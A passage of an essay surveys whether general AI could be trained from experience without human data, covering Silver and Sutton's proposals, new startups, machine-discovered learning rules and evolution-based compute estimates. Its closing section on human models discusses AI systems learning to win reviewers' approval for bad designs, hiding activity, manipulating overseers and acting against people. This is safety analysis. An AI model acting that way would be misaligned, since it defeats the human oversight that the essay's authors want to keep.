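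A common rule is to pick the candidate with the highest *expected improvement*, the average amount by which it should beat the best result so far, with failures counted as zero. Suppose the hardest material found so far scores 10. The model predicts a score of 10 for material A, with a standard deviation of 1, and 9 for material B, with a standard deviation of 4. If the errors follow a normal distribution, the expected improvement is about 0.4 for A and 1.1 for B. The program tests B, which is probably softer than A but has a better chance of being much harder than the best material so far. AlphaZero's search favours uncertain moves for a similar reason.

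This program chooses experiments without using any text, but people chose the goal of finding hard materials and listed the candidates. Minimo was less constrained because it proposed its own mathematical conjectures, but it had no way to measure which were worth proving. To choose between working on batteries and enzymes, a program would need information about what each is good for. Developers currently get that information from human text, and none of the specialised models has an obvious way to learn it from measurements alone.

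## Who still pursues general AI without human data?

By 2025, nearly every laboratory trying to build general AI started from a model trained on human text. The best-known dissenters were David Silver, who led AlphaZero, and Richard Sutton, who wrote "The Bitter Lesson". They published a joint manifesto that April, and each has since started a company. Their companies differ on where an agent should get its experience.

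### The "era of experience"

Silver and Sutton (2025), in *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, divide recent AI into periods. In the "era of simulation", agents like AlphaZero mastered closed problems with exact rewards, but this success never extended to open-ended, real-world problems. Language models could handle that wider range of problems in the "era of human data", but lost the earlier agents' ability to discover knowledge for themselves. Silver and Sutton expect the next era to combine that ability with the breadth of language models, and the amount of data from experience to eventually far exceed the amount of human data.

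Silver and Sutton argue that in mathematics, coding and science, developers have used most of the human data that could still improve a strong model, or soon will. Human text also can't contain a theorem or a technology that nobody has thought of yet. A machine trained on the reasoning of 1,000 years ago might have explained a physical problem in religious terms, and one trained on the reasoning of 300 years ago would have explained it in Newtonian terms. People got beyond each way of thinking by testing their ideas against the world, and Silver and Sutton think machines will have to do the same.

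The agents they propose differ from chatbots in four ways:

- They learn from one long *stream* of experience. A health assistant might follow somebody's sleep and diet for months, whereas a chatbot usually carries little over from one conversation to the next.
- They *act and observe* by more means than conversation, for instance by running code or operating a telescope.
- Their *rewards are grounded*, meaning that they come from the consequences of an action. An expert can rate a cake recipe by reading it, but a grounded reward would come from somebody who had eaten the cake.
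- They *plan and reason* in ways that needn't resemble human thought. The health assistant could use a learned model of the world to predict how its advice would change the user's heart rate.

Somebody still has to decide which consequences matter. Silver and Sutton suggest a network that turns a user's request into a reward. For "help me learn Spanish", it might base the reward on exam results, and it would adjust over time according to how satisfied the user is. A small amount of human data could then direct a large amount of learning.

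"Welcome to the Era of Experience" proposes agents that learn "predominantly" from experience, rather than entirely from scratch, and a language model's reasoning may help to choose their actions. Its main example is AlphaProof, which began with about 100,000 human proofs and generated 100 million more. AlphaProof was also pretrained on human text and practised on problems written by humans. It is good evidence that experience can take a system far beyond the examples it started with, but no evidence that a system can do without them.

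Silver and Sutton also make a stronger claim, that agents trained in the human-centred way "cannot go beyond existing human knowledge". Later results count strongly against this. OpenAI's proof about the Navier–Stokes equations came from a language model. In November 2026, the newsletter writer thezvi reported in *AI #196* that Anthropic's Claude and the mathematician Levent Alpöge had proved the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture about prime numbers, and that Anthropic had then used Claude to cut the formal proof from 17.4 million lines of Lean to 76,000. If these results hold up, systems that started from human text have gone well beyond what any human had written. RL may deserve much of the credit, which would fit the milder claim that imitation alone isn't enough.

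### Why not start from a language model?

Sutton took a harder line in September 2025, in an interview that Patel published as *Richard Sutton*. Patel argued, as most laboratories would, that imitating people gives a model a reasonable prior, so it gets some answers right and can then learn from experience. He asked Sutton why that would be the wrong place to begin.

Sutton replied that a language model learns what a person would say rather than what will happen, and that it doesn't change when a user responds unexpectedly. Patel objected that models do adjust within a conversation, as when one switches to another approach after its first attempt at a maths problem starts to fail. They disagree mostly about how long the change lasts. Patel was describing in-context learning, while Sutton wants each surprise to alter the network's parameters.

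Sutton also argued that pretraining provides no prior, because next-token prediction has no goal that would make one reply right and another wrong. Patel pointed to models trained with RL to solve olympiad problems. Sutton accepted that these models had in some way been given a goal, but said that mathematics is more like planning than like learning how the physical world behaves.

I think this concession costs him the argument about priors. Once RL supplies a goal, whatever the model learned earlier can make success more or less likely, which is all a prior has to do. Nor is this confined to mathematics. In the AlphaStar team's StarCraft tests and OpenAI's VPT experiments in Minecraft, RL got almost nowhere from a random start and did well after imitation. (DreamerV3 later found diamonds in Minecraft from scratch, though with an easier interface.)

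His remaining argument was historical. He agreed that starting with human knowledge is not bad in principle, but said that in practice it has always turned out badly. He speculated that this is because researchers get attached to that knowledge and lose to people with more scalable methods. Go fits the pattern, since AlphaGo Zero beat AlphaGo Master, but StarCraft so far does not.

Patel and Sutton also disagreed about how children learn. Patel cited the anthropologist Joseph Henrich, who argues that nobody could work out alone how to hunt a seal in the Arctic, find the right bait and prepare the meat safely, so each generation has to copy its elders first. Sutton agreed with Henrich but called this a small addition to the trial-and-error learning that people share with other animals. He said that if we understood a squirrel, we would be almost all the way to understanding human intelligence.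 That may be true, but most of what people want from general AI seems to be in what humans learn from each other.

Sutton had a better answer when Patel asked whether a reward carries enough information to teach somebody a job. He said the reward is only a small part of what an agent learns from, and that the agent also uses everything it senses to learn a model of what its actions lead to. DreamerV3 already works like this, and *Agent Learning via Early Experience* (2025) applies a similar idea to language models. The agent tries its own actions and trains on the situations that follow, without an external reward. So this part of Sutton's programme can start from a pretrained model.

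Sutton relies on value functions to handle rewards that take years to arrive, such as the sale of a start-up. A chess player who captures a piece becomes more confident of winning, and that rise in confidence rewards the capture immediately. The noughts-and-crosses program learned about forks in the same way. This process still needs an occasional success to work back from.

Sutton made the most awkward admission for his own side when Patel asked whether RL had ever shown as much transfer as a general agent would need. "We're not seeing transfer anywhere," he said. In his view, current training methods solve the problems they are given, but nothing in them favours solutions that also work elsewhere. When a network does generalise well, he thought, it is because researchers adjusted it until it did. He included language models in this criticism, but a language model has at least read about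 most of the situations it will face, so an agent without human text would need good generalisation even more.

Both replies to the interview accepted part of Sutton's argument. Patel's strongest version of Sutton's position was that if models can't learn on the job, scaling won't fix that, and an architecture that could learn this way would make a separate training phase unnecessary. He still thought that imitation and RL complement each other. Karpathy, in a post called "Animals vs. Ghosts", described language models as ghosts distilled from human documents. They aren't built like animals, but he thought they might be to animals roughly what aeroplanes are to birds. He also wanted researchers to keep borrowing ideas from animals, such as curiosity.

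*Learn2Play Bench* (2026) tested how well language-model agents learn on the job by comparing them with college students in games whose rules the players had to discover over repeated attempts. After a poor attempt, the top students set a new personal best on the next one 33% of the time, compared with 22% for the agents. The agents also repeated themselves more. An agent running Claude Opus 5.5 outscored the best student in two games and scored lower in two others. Each game had only 21 to 30 student players, but comparing agents with the top few is still a demanding standard. The agents clearly can learn from experience, though they seem to explore less than good human players do.

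### Ineffable Intelligence

Silver left DeepMind to run Ineffable Intelligence, a London company registered in November 2025, and became a director in January 2026. The Decoder's *Google Deepmind pioneer David Silver departs to found AI startup* quotes its aim as an "endlessly learning superintelligence that self-discovers the foundations of all knowledge". In April 2026 the company raised $1.1 billion at a valuation of $5.1 billion, from investors including Sequoia, Lightspeed, Nvidia and Google. The funding shows that investors, at least, will now pay for learning from scratch, contrary to the old complaint that nobody would. In June the company arranged to use Nvidia's Vera Rubin chips through Google's cloud service (Adshead, 2026, *Ineffable Intelligence strikes Google Cloud deal for Vera Rubin GPU power*).

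In City AM's *Former Deepmind star lands $1.1bn backing for AI startup*, Silver calls human data a fossil fuel that provided an amazing shortcut, and compares systems that learn for themselves to a renewable fuel. Patel had already used the same comparison in his written reply to Sutton, but reached the opposite conclusion. He argued that although coal and oil will run out, no society could have gone straight from water wheels to solar panels without them.

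The company plans to train "superlearners" in simulated environments. This is a surprising choice after the 2025 paper, which attributed the limits of earlier agents to the gap between simulation and reality and proposed learning from streams of real experience instead. The likely reason is speed. The same paper notes that real experience is slow to collect, since even a well-designed drug has to go through trials, and AlphaZero's method needed millions of games. But Silver has not said publicly what the simulations will contain, so outsiders can't judge how he would avoid the problem that limited XLand, whose agents could only learn about XLand.

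His staff know that problem well. In September the company named six "cofounders", though they joined months after it began. Three of them, Junhyuk Oh, Wojciech Czarnecki and Chris Apps, had worked with Silver on AlphaStar (Kahn, 2026, *Ineffable Intelligence adds 6 "cofounders," hiring from Google DeepMind and InstaDeep*). Oh will run the company's RL research. Czarnecki also helped create XLand. The others are Lasse Espeholt, who worked on weather models at Google, Alexandre Laterre, a former head of research at the AI company InstaDeep, and Heather Gorham, who came from one of Ineffable's first investors.

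By August 2026 Ineffable Intelligence had published no paper, demonstration or benchmark result. FutureSearch's *How Long Will David Silver's Ineffable Intelligence Stay Dark?* gives a median forecast of February 2028 for its first public result, with an 80% interval from February 2027 to June 2030. The forecasters reason that the company's computing cluster started running only in June, that new RL environments take a year or two to mature, and that Silver prefers a single dramatic announcement to regular updates. They think the first headline result will most likely come from games or simulated worlds (33%) or mathematics (18%), and they give a 23% chance of no result by the end of 2028. Their median forecast for a model that could compete with the leading ones is June 2035.

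These forecasts deserve limited weight because Ineffable has released almost no information. They also predict when the company will publish, which is little evidence of whether its method works. A superhuman result in another game would not settle that question either, since AlphaZero achieved one in 2017. It would be more informative if an agent trained in simulation did something useful outside it.

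### Oak Lab and the "big world"

Sutton doubts that simulation can ever be rich enough. He and his former student Khurram Javed founded Oak Lab to build agents that never stop learning from their own experience. Sequoia Capital reports that they consider synthetic data "a big mistake" because of what they call the *big world hypothesis*. On this view, the world is so much more complex than any agent or simulator that an agent can only approximate it and must keep updating its approximation.

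A learner too small to store everything about its world can predict better if it keeps updating. Suppose a program can store only one number and has to predict tomorrow's temperature in a place that averages 0°C in January and 20°C in July. The best fixed number is 10, which is wrong by about 10 degrees in both months. If the program instead keeps moving its number towards the latest reading, the number will be near 0 in January and near 20 in July, and the program will still store only one number. A bigger program could store the whole seasonal pattern. But if the world is always bigger than the learner, even a bigger program will face some patterns it can't store, and updating will help it predict those.

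Sutton gave Patel a more practical example. A new employee becomes useful by learning how the company works and what its clients like, and nobody could have taught them all of that beforehand. This is a strong argument for learning on the job but a weaker one against pretraining, because an employee who can already read and do arithmetic will pick up the rest sooner. The example also counts against Silver's plan, because an agent will meet things outside the simulator that the simulator left out. A superlearner would therefore have to keep learning after it leaves the simulator.

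Present networks have difficulty learning continually because training on something new often damages what they learned before, a problem called *catastrophic forgetting*. Sutton says it is "totally curable" with the ideas behind continual backprop, an algorithm from his group that repeatedly resets a few of a network's least-used units. The group developed the algorithm mainly because networks tend to lose the ability to learn anything new after long training. That is a different problem, so his claim about forgetting still needs its own evidence.

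The company shares its name with OaK, Sutton's design for an agent. The name stands for "Options and Knowledge", according to *The Era of Experience*, yima-gu's (2025) notes on one of his talks. An *option* is a course of action lasting many steps, such as walking to the station, which lets an agent plan without considering every footstep. Sutton and Javed eventually aim to build a mind with a trillion parameters that runs on 20 watts, roughly the power a human brain uses. Sutton told an audience in Singapore that language models would one day look like a "momentary fixation of the world" (NUS, *Experience beats knowledge*), but he still credits them with about a quarter of intelligence.

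### A learning rule discovered by machine

The best recent result for the from-scratch side came from DeepMind shortly before Silver left. In *Discovering State-of-the-art Reinforcement Learning Algorithms*, Oh, Farquhar and colleagues (2025) had a program discover the learning rule, the formula that adjusts an agent after each experience. In noughts and crosses, a person decided what the agent should predict (the final result) and how it should correct the prediction (by moving it towards the value of the next position). With the new method, called DiscoRL, the program discovered both.

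The method has two loops. In the inner loop, an agent plays a game and makes some predictions whose meaning nobody has specified. A second network, the meta-network, takes the agent's actions, predictions and rewards as input and outputs targets for the agent to move towards. The meta-network is therefore the learning rule. In the outer loop, the program measures how well agents trained by this rule perform and adjusts the meta-network so that later agents get more reward. During this process, some of the predictions came to signal that a large reward was approaching, or that the agent was about to become less certain what to do.

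The team discovered a rule, Disco57, on 57 Atari games. New agents trained with it averaged 13.86 times the human score, excluding the top and bottom quarters of results, and beat every earlier rule designed by people, according to davidlxu (2026), in *[Paper Notes] Discovering state-of-the-art reinforcement learning algorithms*. Because the rule came from those same games, its success on other benchmarks is more interesting: it also worked on Procgen, the survival game Crafter and NetHack, a notoriously difficult dungeon game. A rule discovered on a more varied set of 103 environments did even better.

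This supports one of Clune's three pillars, that an AI-generating algorithm should learn how to learn. Lehman (2025), who had worked with Clune on POET, notes that machine learning had come to depend less and less on human expertise, while people still designed the algorithms. Progress has also been quick. As recently as 2020, *Discovering Reinforcement Learning Algorithms*, by Oh, Hessel and colleagues, reported only "non-trivial" performance on Atari from a rule discovered entirely in toy environments. Oh, Czarnecki and Silver all worked on that paper, so Ineffable has much of the relevant experience.

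DiscoRL also suggests a way round the big-world objection. A simulator may lack most of the facts about the real world and still be a good place to discover how to learn facts. So far, nobody has shown this outside simulated games. Each Disco agent starts from scratch and learns a single task, so only the learning rule carries over between tasks. An agent that never finds a reward would still have little to learn from.

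The search also takes a lot of experience, about 34 billion steps of play in the case of Disco57. *GREMLIN* (2026) describes an attempt at the same procedure with randomly generated environments instead of Atari games and about 1/150 as much experience. Its agents received short lists of numbers rather than images, which should take less practice to learn from, but the researchers did not establish that training had run long enough. If easily generated random environments can produce good learning rules, the problem of supplying environments becomes much easier, because they wouldn't have to resemble anything real.

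### Pretraining on the output of programs

Another way to avoid human data is to keep next-token prediction but replace the text. In Cowsik and colleagues' self-play pretraining, a network learns to predict the output of short programs that a second network proposes. If a program prints 3, 7, 3, 7, 3, the network has to detect the repetition and continue it. Other programs count, copy a passage with one change, or nest one pattern inside another. Each program is new, so the network can't memorise the answers and has to learn to infer the kind of program from its earlier output. This skill carries over to natural data, perhaps because text and music also contain repetition and nesting.

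This approach avoids two problems that held back game-playing agents. The correct answer is available at every step, so the network doesn't have to stumble on a rare reward, and a computer can produce new programs without anyone designing a world. The approach could give a network the general habits of learning that Karpathy thinks matter most in pretraining. But it can't supply knowledge of the world, which the network would still have to get from people or its own experience.

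## Was the shift to language models contingent?

People who ask whether AI could have taken another path may mean several things. One is whether language models would still have come first if a few researchers or companies had decided differently. Another is whether agents trained from scratch would have reached general ability with the money and time that language models received. A third is whether such agents could still reach it. These questions can have different answers. For example, OpenAI's choice of text might have been a lucky accident even if agents trained in games would never have reached general ability.

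### Games and text at OpenAI

OpenAI worked on games and text side by side for years. Wojciech Zaremba, the co-founder who led its robotics team, said in 2021 that OpenAI had started "all sorts of projects" without a clear idea of what it wanted to build. According to a transcript posted by gwern, a pseudonymous writer on AI, Zaremba thought Elon Musk had suggested Dota 2. The aim was to choose a game so complicated that nobody could deny the progress. Some colleagues had thought RL might be a dead end, and people said existing RL methods had no chance at Dota. To the team's surprise, those methods worked extremely well with enough computation.

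Meanwhile, other OpenAI researchers trained a model to predict the next character in Amazon reviews. It learned to tell favourable reviews from unfavourable ones as well as the best systems of the time, although it had not been trained for that task. Greg Brockman, another co-founder, cited this result in Y Combinator's talk *Building Dota Bots That Beat Pros* as a reason to expect new kinds of behaviour from larger models.

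According to the newsletter The Algorithmic Bridge, a magazine feature by Steven Levy credits Alec Radford and Ilya Sutskever with the work that led to GPT-1. Radford kept trying to build a language model that could generate text, and Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist, immediately saw the value of the Transformer, which Google researchers had published in 2017. Radford and his collaborators then built GPT-1. Longreads' *What OpenAI Really Wants* (2023) reports that they trained the model on 7,000 unpublished books, many of them romance, fantasy and adventure stories.

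OpenAI eventually stopped its games and robotics work to concentrate on language models. According to a TubeGraph interview summary that appears to be machine-generated, Bob McGrew, a former head of research at OpenAI, called the decision painful but critical. He also said that the Dota project had convinced the company that it could solve problems by increasing scale. If so, the success of an agent trained from scratch helped persuade OpenAI to spend heavily on language models.

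Zaremba's account is probably the most useful, because he gave it before ChatGPT existed and explained why he had closed his own team. His main reason was that progress came fastest where data was plentiful, and robotics had little of it. He added that a robotics company would probably have continued. VentureBeat's *OpenAI disbands its robotics research team* suggests that money may have mattered too, since robotics is expensive and Microsoft had agreed to invest $1 billion in OpenAI and to sell products based on its work.

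### Would language models have come first anyway?

Even if Radford had worked on something else, the text would still have been on the web for anyone to download, and other laboratories were already training on it. According to Contrary Research, an investor's research site, Google's BERT and OpenAI's GPT-2 had shown signs that scale helped before Kaplan and colleagues measured its benefits. David Luan, who had also worked at OpenAI, said that AI developers were "all trying relatively similar ideas" and that an early lead rarely compounded, according to another summary from TubeGraph.

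BERT learned to fill in missing words, while GPT-3 learned to continue a passage, which let users give it a new task by typing a few examples. Google's work on BERT therefore doesn't prove that the company would soon have built something like GPT-3. *The Scaling Hypothesis*, an essay on gwern's website, says that most observers, including its author, were surprised that GPT-3 didn't run into diminishing returns. GPT-3 was more than ten times the size of any earlier neural network, and a laboratory that expected diminishing returns would have had little reason to pay for it.

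Without OpenAI, the first model like GPT-3 might have arrived a few years later. Agents trained from scratch would have come first only if they had reached general ability during that delay. DeepMind kept working on them after GPT-3, but by 2023 its Adaptive Agent could learn new tasks only in XLand, so a delay of two or three years would probably not have changed the order. OpenAI's decisions seem to have affected who built the first general language model, and when, more than whether language models came first.

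Internal records could change this answer. If they showed that Google and others had considered building a very large text generator and rejected the idea, the delay might have been much longer than a few years. If they showed plans for such a model from before GPT-3, the shift would look even less contingent.

### A world without an internet archive

Language models also depended on people having put an enormous amount of writing online, which no AI laboratory controlled. Suppose people hadn't done so, but computer chips had developed as they did.

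Without the internet, researchers could still have trained language models on printed books. At 100,000 words each, GPT-1's 7,000 books contained about 700 million words, so a single library could have supplied enough text to start. GPT-3's 300 billion tokens would have taken more than two million books. Scanning that many is expensive but feasible, and Google has scanned far more. A laboratory might have needed fewer to get some benefit. *RL Excursions during Pre-Training* found that RL started to help a small model after 4 billion tokens of pre-training, or about 30,000 books. Language models would probably have come later and cost more, but researchers would still have had a reason to build them.

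If no written records had existed, developers could have trained on video, but Zaremba pointed out that video takes orders of magnitude more computation, because a word conveys a lot of information in a few bits and an image needs far more. Agents trained from scratch would have had much less competition, but they would still have had trouble finding rewards by chance, and somebody would still have had to build worlds to train them in.

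The thought experiment helps explain why the text route took fewer resources, but it doesn't show whether the other route would have worked. Human history doesn't show this either. People were intelligent long before they could write, so general intelligence can't require a written archive. But evolution had already shaped their brains, and they learned from each other by talking.

A substitute for text might not need to contain the same facts. If a model mainly needs what Karpathy, speaking to Patel, called a "cognitive core" of methods for solving problems, it might get this from program outputs like those Cowsik and colleagues use. Nobody has yet achieved this.

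### Did the hardware choose the winner?

Hooker (2020) argues in *The Hardware Lottery* that some ideas win because they suit the available hardware and software, not because they are better than the alternatives. Neural networks lost out for a long time because ordinary processors were badly suited to the large matrix multiplications they required, even though most of the necessary algorithms had existed for decades. GPUs, designed for video games, could do many simple calculations at once. In 2012 a Google team used 16,000 processor cores to train a network that recognised cats, and a year later another team solved the same task with two cores and four GPUs.

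Text suits this kind of hardware especially well. When a Transformer trains on a passage of 1,000 tokens, it can predict all of them in parallel, because the whole passage already exists. An agent must see the result of its first action before it can choose its second. Laboratories can run thousands of games side by side, but the simulator often runs on ordinary processors, and the faster chips may have to wait for it. XLand-MiniGrid and Craftax later avoided this delay, but only for simple worlds and after most of the money had moved to language models.

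Hardware therefore probably put from-scratch agents at a disadvantage, but it doesn't seem to have been decisive. These agents also used neural networks, so they benefited from the same chips as language models, and the Adaptive Agent was built around a Transformer. Capsule networks, Hooker's example of a neglected idea, were an unusual image-recognition design that ran reasonably well on ordinary processors but extremely slowly on GPUs and TPUs. DeepMind had no such trouble using its chips for AlphaStar, which may have taken about as much computation as GPT-3.

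Hardware may matter more now. According to Hooker, developing a new chip typically costs $30–80 million and takes two or three years, so manufacturers prefer to design for methods that are already popular. *Beyond Moore's Law* (2025) warns that optimising chips for Transformers could hold back alternatives such as text diffusion, which refines a whole passage at once. *First Tragedy, then Parse* (2023) points out that the dominant kind of research also shapes the hardware, and advises researchers to write algorithms for new types of chip before these become widely available. Language models' current hardware advantage is therefore partly a result of their success.

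### Would the same money have been enough?

Before GPT-3, from-scratch RL was well resourced. OpenAI's robot hand had 13,000 years of simulated experience by 2019, but the best version unscrambled a Rubik's Cube only about 20% to 60% of the time, as VentureBeat reported.

After GPT-3, the two approaches were no longer tried at comparable scale. The Adaptive Agent had less than 1/300 as many parameters as GPT-3, and nobody built a much larger version. Later language models used more than a thousand times as much computation as GPT-3. No laboratory has published results from an agent trained from scratch at anything like that scale, so there is no published evidence that the approach fails there.

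The Adaptive Agent's scores improved with a bigger network, a longer memory and more tasks, but more computation alone would most likely have produced only a better player of XLand. A fairer comparison would also give the agents' developers enough money to hire thousands of people to build worlds. In a different history, the companies that now buy environments for language models might have bought them for agents trained from scratch. Those agents would have needed a sequence of worlds leading from coloured shapes to, say, bookkeeping, each easy enough for an agent that had mastered the one before. POET showed that this kind of progression can work for obstacle courses, but nobody has shown how to create one for office work.

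For this reason the answer is probably no, at least in the five or six years since GPT-3, but the evidence is much weaker than the evidence about which approach would have come first. A laboratory could improve it with an expensive experiment, training a from-scratch agent with as much computation as a modern language model, in far more varied worlds, and regularly testing it on tasks unlike any in those worlds. If its scores on those tasks rose steadily with computation, the approach would look underfunded. If it kept improving only in its training worlds, lack of money was not the main problem.

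### Evolution as an upper bound

Clune's main evidence that learning from scratch could succeed was evolution. How much computation would it take to repeat that process on a computer?

Shulman and Bostrom (2012), in *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?*, estimated the computation needed to simulate the evolution of nervous systems. They assumed that 10²⁵ neurons, mostly in insects, were alive at any time, and that a computer had to simulate a billion years of evolution in one year. This would take 10³¹ to 10⁴⁴ operations per second, depending on how detailed the simulated neurons were, or about 3 × 10³⁸ to 3 × 10⁵¹ FLOP over the year. However, the least computationally demanding neuron model they mention would put the bottom of the range at 10³⁴ operations per second, not 10³¹.

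Ajeya Cotra made a similar estimate in a 2020 report that used biology to forecast when AI might transform the world:

10¹⁶ seconds × 10²⁵ FLOP per second = 10⁴¹ FLOP

The first number is about 300 million years, and the second is a guess at the combined computation of all animals' nervous systems. Their product is 10⁴¹, the figure used in *Revisiting the Evolution Anchor in the Biological Anchors Report*, although Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026) gives the total as 10⁴⁵. *Revisiting the Evolution Anchor* suggests 1.79 × 10⁴⁰ as a possible replacement for 10⁴¹, a small change compared with the other uncertainties.

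Companies have published little about how much computation their 2026 models used. Epoch AI estimated that Grok 4, released in 2025, used 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. Astral Codex Ten cites growth of about 3.6 times a year, which would put the largest runs of 2026 near 2 × 10²⁷. Cotra's figure is about 50 trillion times larger. Closing that gap would take about 25 more years at the same rate, and companies probably can't keep increasing their spending for that long.

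Learning from scratch may need far less than Cotra's 10⁴¹ FLOP. Cold Takes' *"Biological anchors" is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines* defends estimates like this as limits on what AI might require, with evolution supplying the upper limit. Natural selection wasn't directed at intelligence, and much of it acted on things like immune systems. Engineers could select for intelligence directly and test each candidate without simulating its whole life. Shulman and Bostrom say that, for all anyone knows, such shortcuts could reduce the computation needed by 5, 10 or 25 orders of magnitude. A reduction of 14 orders of magnitude would bring Cotra's figure down to about the size of today's largest training runs, and a reduction of 25 would leave 10¹⁶ FLOP, which an ordinary laptop could do in a few hours.

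The estimate could also be too low, because a programmer would have to simulate the physical world that animals lived in. Nuño Sempere argues in *A concern about the evolutionary anchor* that Cotra counted only the computation done by neurons, and that simulating an animal's surroundings could add many orders of magnitude. A reply to the post suggests that agents might instead play fairly simple games for a very long time. Shulman and Bostrom likewise expect an artificial environment designed to reward reasoning to be more efficient than a copy of nature, though XLand illustrates how hard it is to design one. Robots in the real world would not need a simulation, but repeating the important stages of evolution with them might take millions of years.

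### How lucky was evolution?

A bigger problem is that evolution may have needed many attempts. Suppose that human-level intelligence develops on only one in a million planets with life. To be reasonably sure of producing it, a programmer might have to simulate about a million planets, which would raise Cotra's figure from 10⁴¹ to 10⁴⁷. The fact that intelligence evolved on Earth doesn't rule this out, because however rare intelligence is, everyone who wonders about it lives on a planet where it evolved.

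Shulman and Bostrom use a coin toss to show how much this matters. If the coin lands heads, God creates ten people in numbered rooms, and if it lands tails, a thousand. You find yourself in one of the first ten rooms. Under the *self-sampling assumption*, you reason as if you were a random member of the group that exists. Everyone is in one of those ten rooms if the coin landed heads, but only 1% of people are if it landed tails, so heads is now 100 times as likely as tails. The *self-indication assumption* adds that your existence is itself evidence for possibilities with more people in them. Before learning your room number, you would then have thought tails 100 times as likely as heads, and learning it would bring you back to even odds.

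Applied to evolution, the self-indication assumption strongly favours the view that intelligence evolves easily, because there would then be more observers like us. Compared with the hypothesis that intelligence evolves on only one planet in 10¹⁰⁰⁰, the odds of easy evolution rise by a factor of 10¹⁰⁰⁰, which would overwhelm almost any evidence from biology. Shulman and Bostrom acknowledge that some people will object to drawing so strong a conclusion from so little. Under the self-sampling assumption alone, the fact that humans evolved may be no evidence of how easily intelligence evolves.

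Other animals offer some evidence that doesn't depend on this dispute. The last common ancestor of humans and octopuses was a tiny wormlike creature that lived at least 560 million years ago. Octopuses have since evolved memory and tool use separately from us, and so have crows and elephants, whose lineages split from ours later. These abilities therefore can't be extraordinarily hard to evolve once an animal has a simple nervous system. But the nervous system itself may have evolved only once, and no other species on Earth has independently reached human-level intelligence, so a very unlikely step could have come before the common ancestor or between octopus-level intelligence and ours.

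Agents trained from scratch could therefore still reach general ability in principle, but evolution gives almost no guidance about whether the computation required would be practical. Smaller experiments might give some. Researchers could measure how much computation it takes to produce an agent as adaptable as a honeybee, whose brain has just under a million neurons, and compare that with an estimate for the bee's own evolution. Learning from scratch would look much more practical if it took 15 orders of magnitude less computation than evolution than if it took three orders less. Success by Ineffable Intelligence outside its own simulations would be more direct evidence, but failure would be harder to interpret, since a better simulator or learning rule might still succeed.

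## What did the shift mean for AI that does not model humans?

A few safety researchers cared which approach won for reasons that had little to do with performance. In *Thoughts on Human Models* (2019), Ramana Kumar of DeepMind and Scott Garrabrant of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) argued that an AI with detailed knowledge of people is harder to check and more dangerous when something goes wrong. They wanted more research on safe AI that does without such knowledge. An agent trained from scratch in an artificial world seemed a natural starting point, while a model trained to predict human text is close to the opposite. The move to language models left few systems to which their proposal applied, though it is much less clear that the agents the proposal favoured would have been safe.

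### Why avoid human models?

Kumar and Garrabrant imagine an AI that designs a transit system for a new city. Its builders aren't sure it is safe, so they first run it on invented cities, and the designs look sensible. How much this should reassure them depends on what the AI knows about the people checking its work. Suppose half of its designs are good, and reviewers approve 90% of the good ones and 10% of the bad ones. An approved design then has a 90% chance of being good. If the AI has learned what reviewers like and 60% of its bad designs are approved, that chance falls to 60%.

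Avoiding human models doesn't remove this problem completely. A team that keeps debugging its system until the designs look right also selects for designs that fool the team. But Kumar and Garrabrant expect this selection to have a weaker effect than directly rewarding the system in training for matching human judgement.

They also worried about ordinary programming mistakes. If somebody accidentally reverses the sign of the objective, a system that solves abstract puzzles will try to fail at them, but one that has learned what people value might try to bring about the opposite of what they value. A good model of human psychology would also help a faulty system hide its activity or manipulate its overseers. And if a system pursues human values, other parties could pressure it by threatening those values. More speculatively, a very detailed model of a person might itself be able to suffer.

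Kumar and Garrabrant conceded that their alternative had serious difficulties. A superhuman theorem prover doesn't by itself make the future better, and somebody still has to turn what people want into problems it can solve. Some tasks, such as designing a transit system, are hard even to describe without describing the people they serve. Puzzles also contain some information about whoever set them, and modelling people might be the best way to do many jobs. They concluded that developers should probably decide early whether to use human models, since these are worth building either very well or not at all.

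"Thoughts on Human Models" (2019) suggested promoting research that makes AI less likely to develop human models by default. Its example was an AI trained in a procedurally generated virtual world, which "seems significantly less likely to develop human models" than one trained on human text and video. This was an active field in 2019, when POET, hide-and-seek and Procgen all appeared, and XLand followed in 2021. The essay's arguments about audits and bugs don't depend on any particular training method, but this suggestion for acting on them relied on the approach that was about to decline.

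### STEM AI and the problem of oversight

In 2020 the safety researcher Evan Hubinger described a more specific version, called STEM AI. Developers would train a model only on abstract problems in science, technology, engineering and mathematics, and inspect its internal workings to make sure it wasn't modeling anything else. Such a model might find cures for major diseases without learning enough about people to deceive them effectively.

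Hubinger saw several weaknesses in STEM AI. In the limit, the best solver of STEM problems would probably have goals that conflict with people's, so safety would depend on keeping its reasoning within the permitted subjects. A system that stayed within them might still build another that didn't. STEM AI also couldn't help researchers make other AI systems safe for people, because its safety depends on not modeling people. It could therefore speed up the development of more powerful AI without making that AI safer.

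By February 2021, when Garrabrant discussed the subject with Rohin Shah, a safety researcher at DeepMind, his main argument had changed. He thought that, with enough work, people might learn to tell whether a model was thinking about physics or about humans. But he saw no hope of telling whether a superintelligent model that was thinking about humans was helping them or manipulating them, so he thought a ban on all thinking about humans would be easier to enforce than a ban on manipulation.

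Shah agreed that the first distinction was easier, though he was more optimistic about the second. He argued that a system's task mostly determines how much it learns about people. A physics system needs little information about people, even if people train it, while a marketing system needs a lot.

Later in the conversation, Shah said he hadn't appreciated that how much a system learns about people depends on what they judge. Feedback on results alone, such as whether a proof is valid, may contain little information about people. If they also judge how the system reached its results, the feedback reflects how they think, and the system will learn from that too. Shah guessed that this could increase what a physics system learns about people tenfold, a number he admitted making up, but would hardly matter for a sales system. In a later summary, he presented this as the main argument against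 avoiding human models, because avoiding them rules out human oversight of the system's reasoning, and that oversight could make the system much safer.

Developers therefore have to choose between two kinds of risk. A system with human guidance learns about its overseers, while a system without it has to develop its own way of reasoning, through something like evolution, and its methods may be hard to understand. Garrabrant thought these risks were too different to rank and wanted research on both. Shah thought the approach with human oversight was more than a hundred times as likely to work, taking practicality into account. He also expected STEM AI to be safer only up to a point. A system slightly smarter than people couldn't trick them if it knew nothing about them, but a vastly smarter one that wanted more resources could quickly learn about people and act against them.

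Garrabrant and Shah also disagreed about what developers would have done if nobody had worried about safety. Garrabrant thought AI would have looked more like programs that just solve problems. Shah expected developers to use human feedback anyway, because writing down a reward is much harder. InstructGPT, published the following year, fits Shah's prediction, but safety researchers had helped develop its training method, so it isn't a clean test.

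### Would agents trained from scratch have modelled people?

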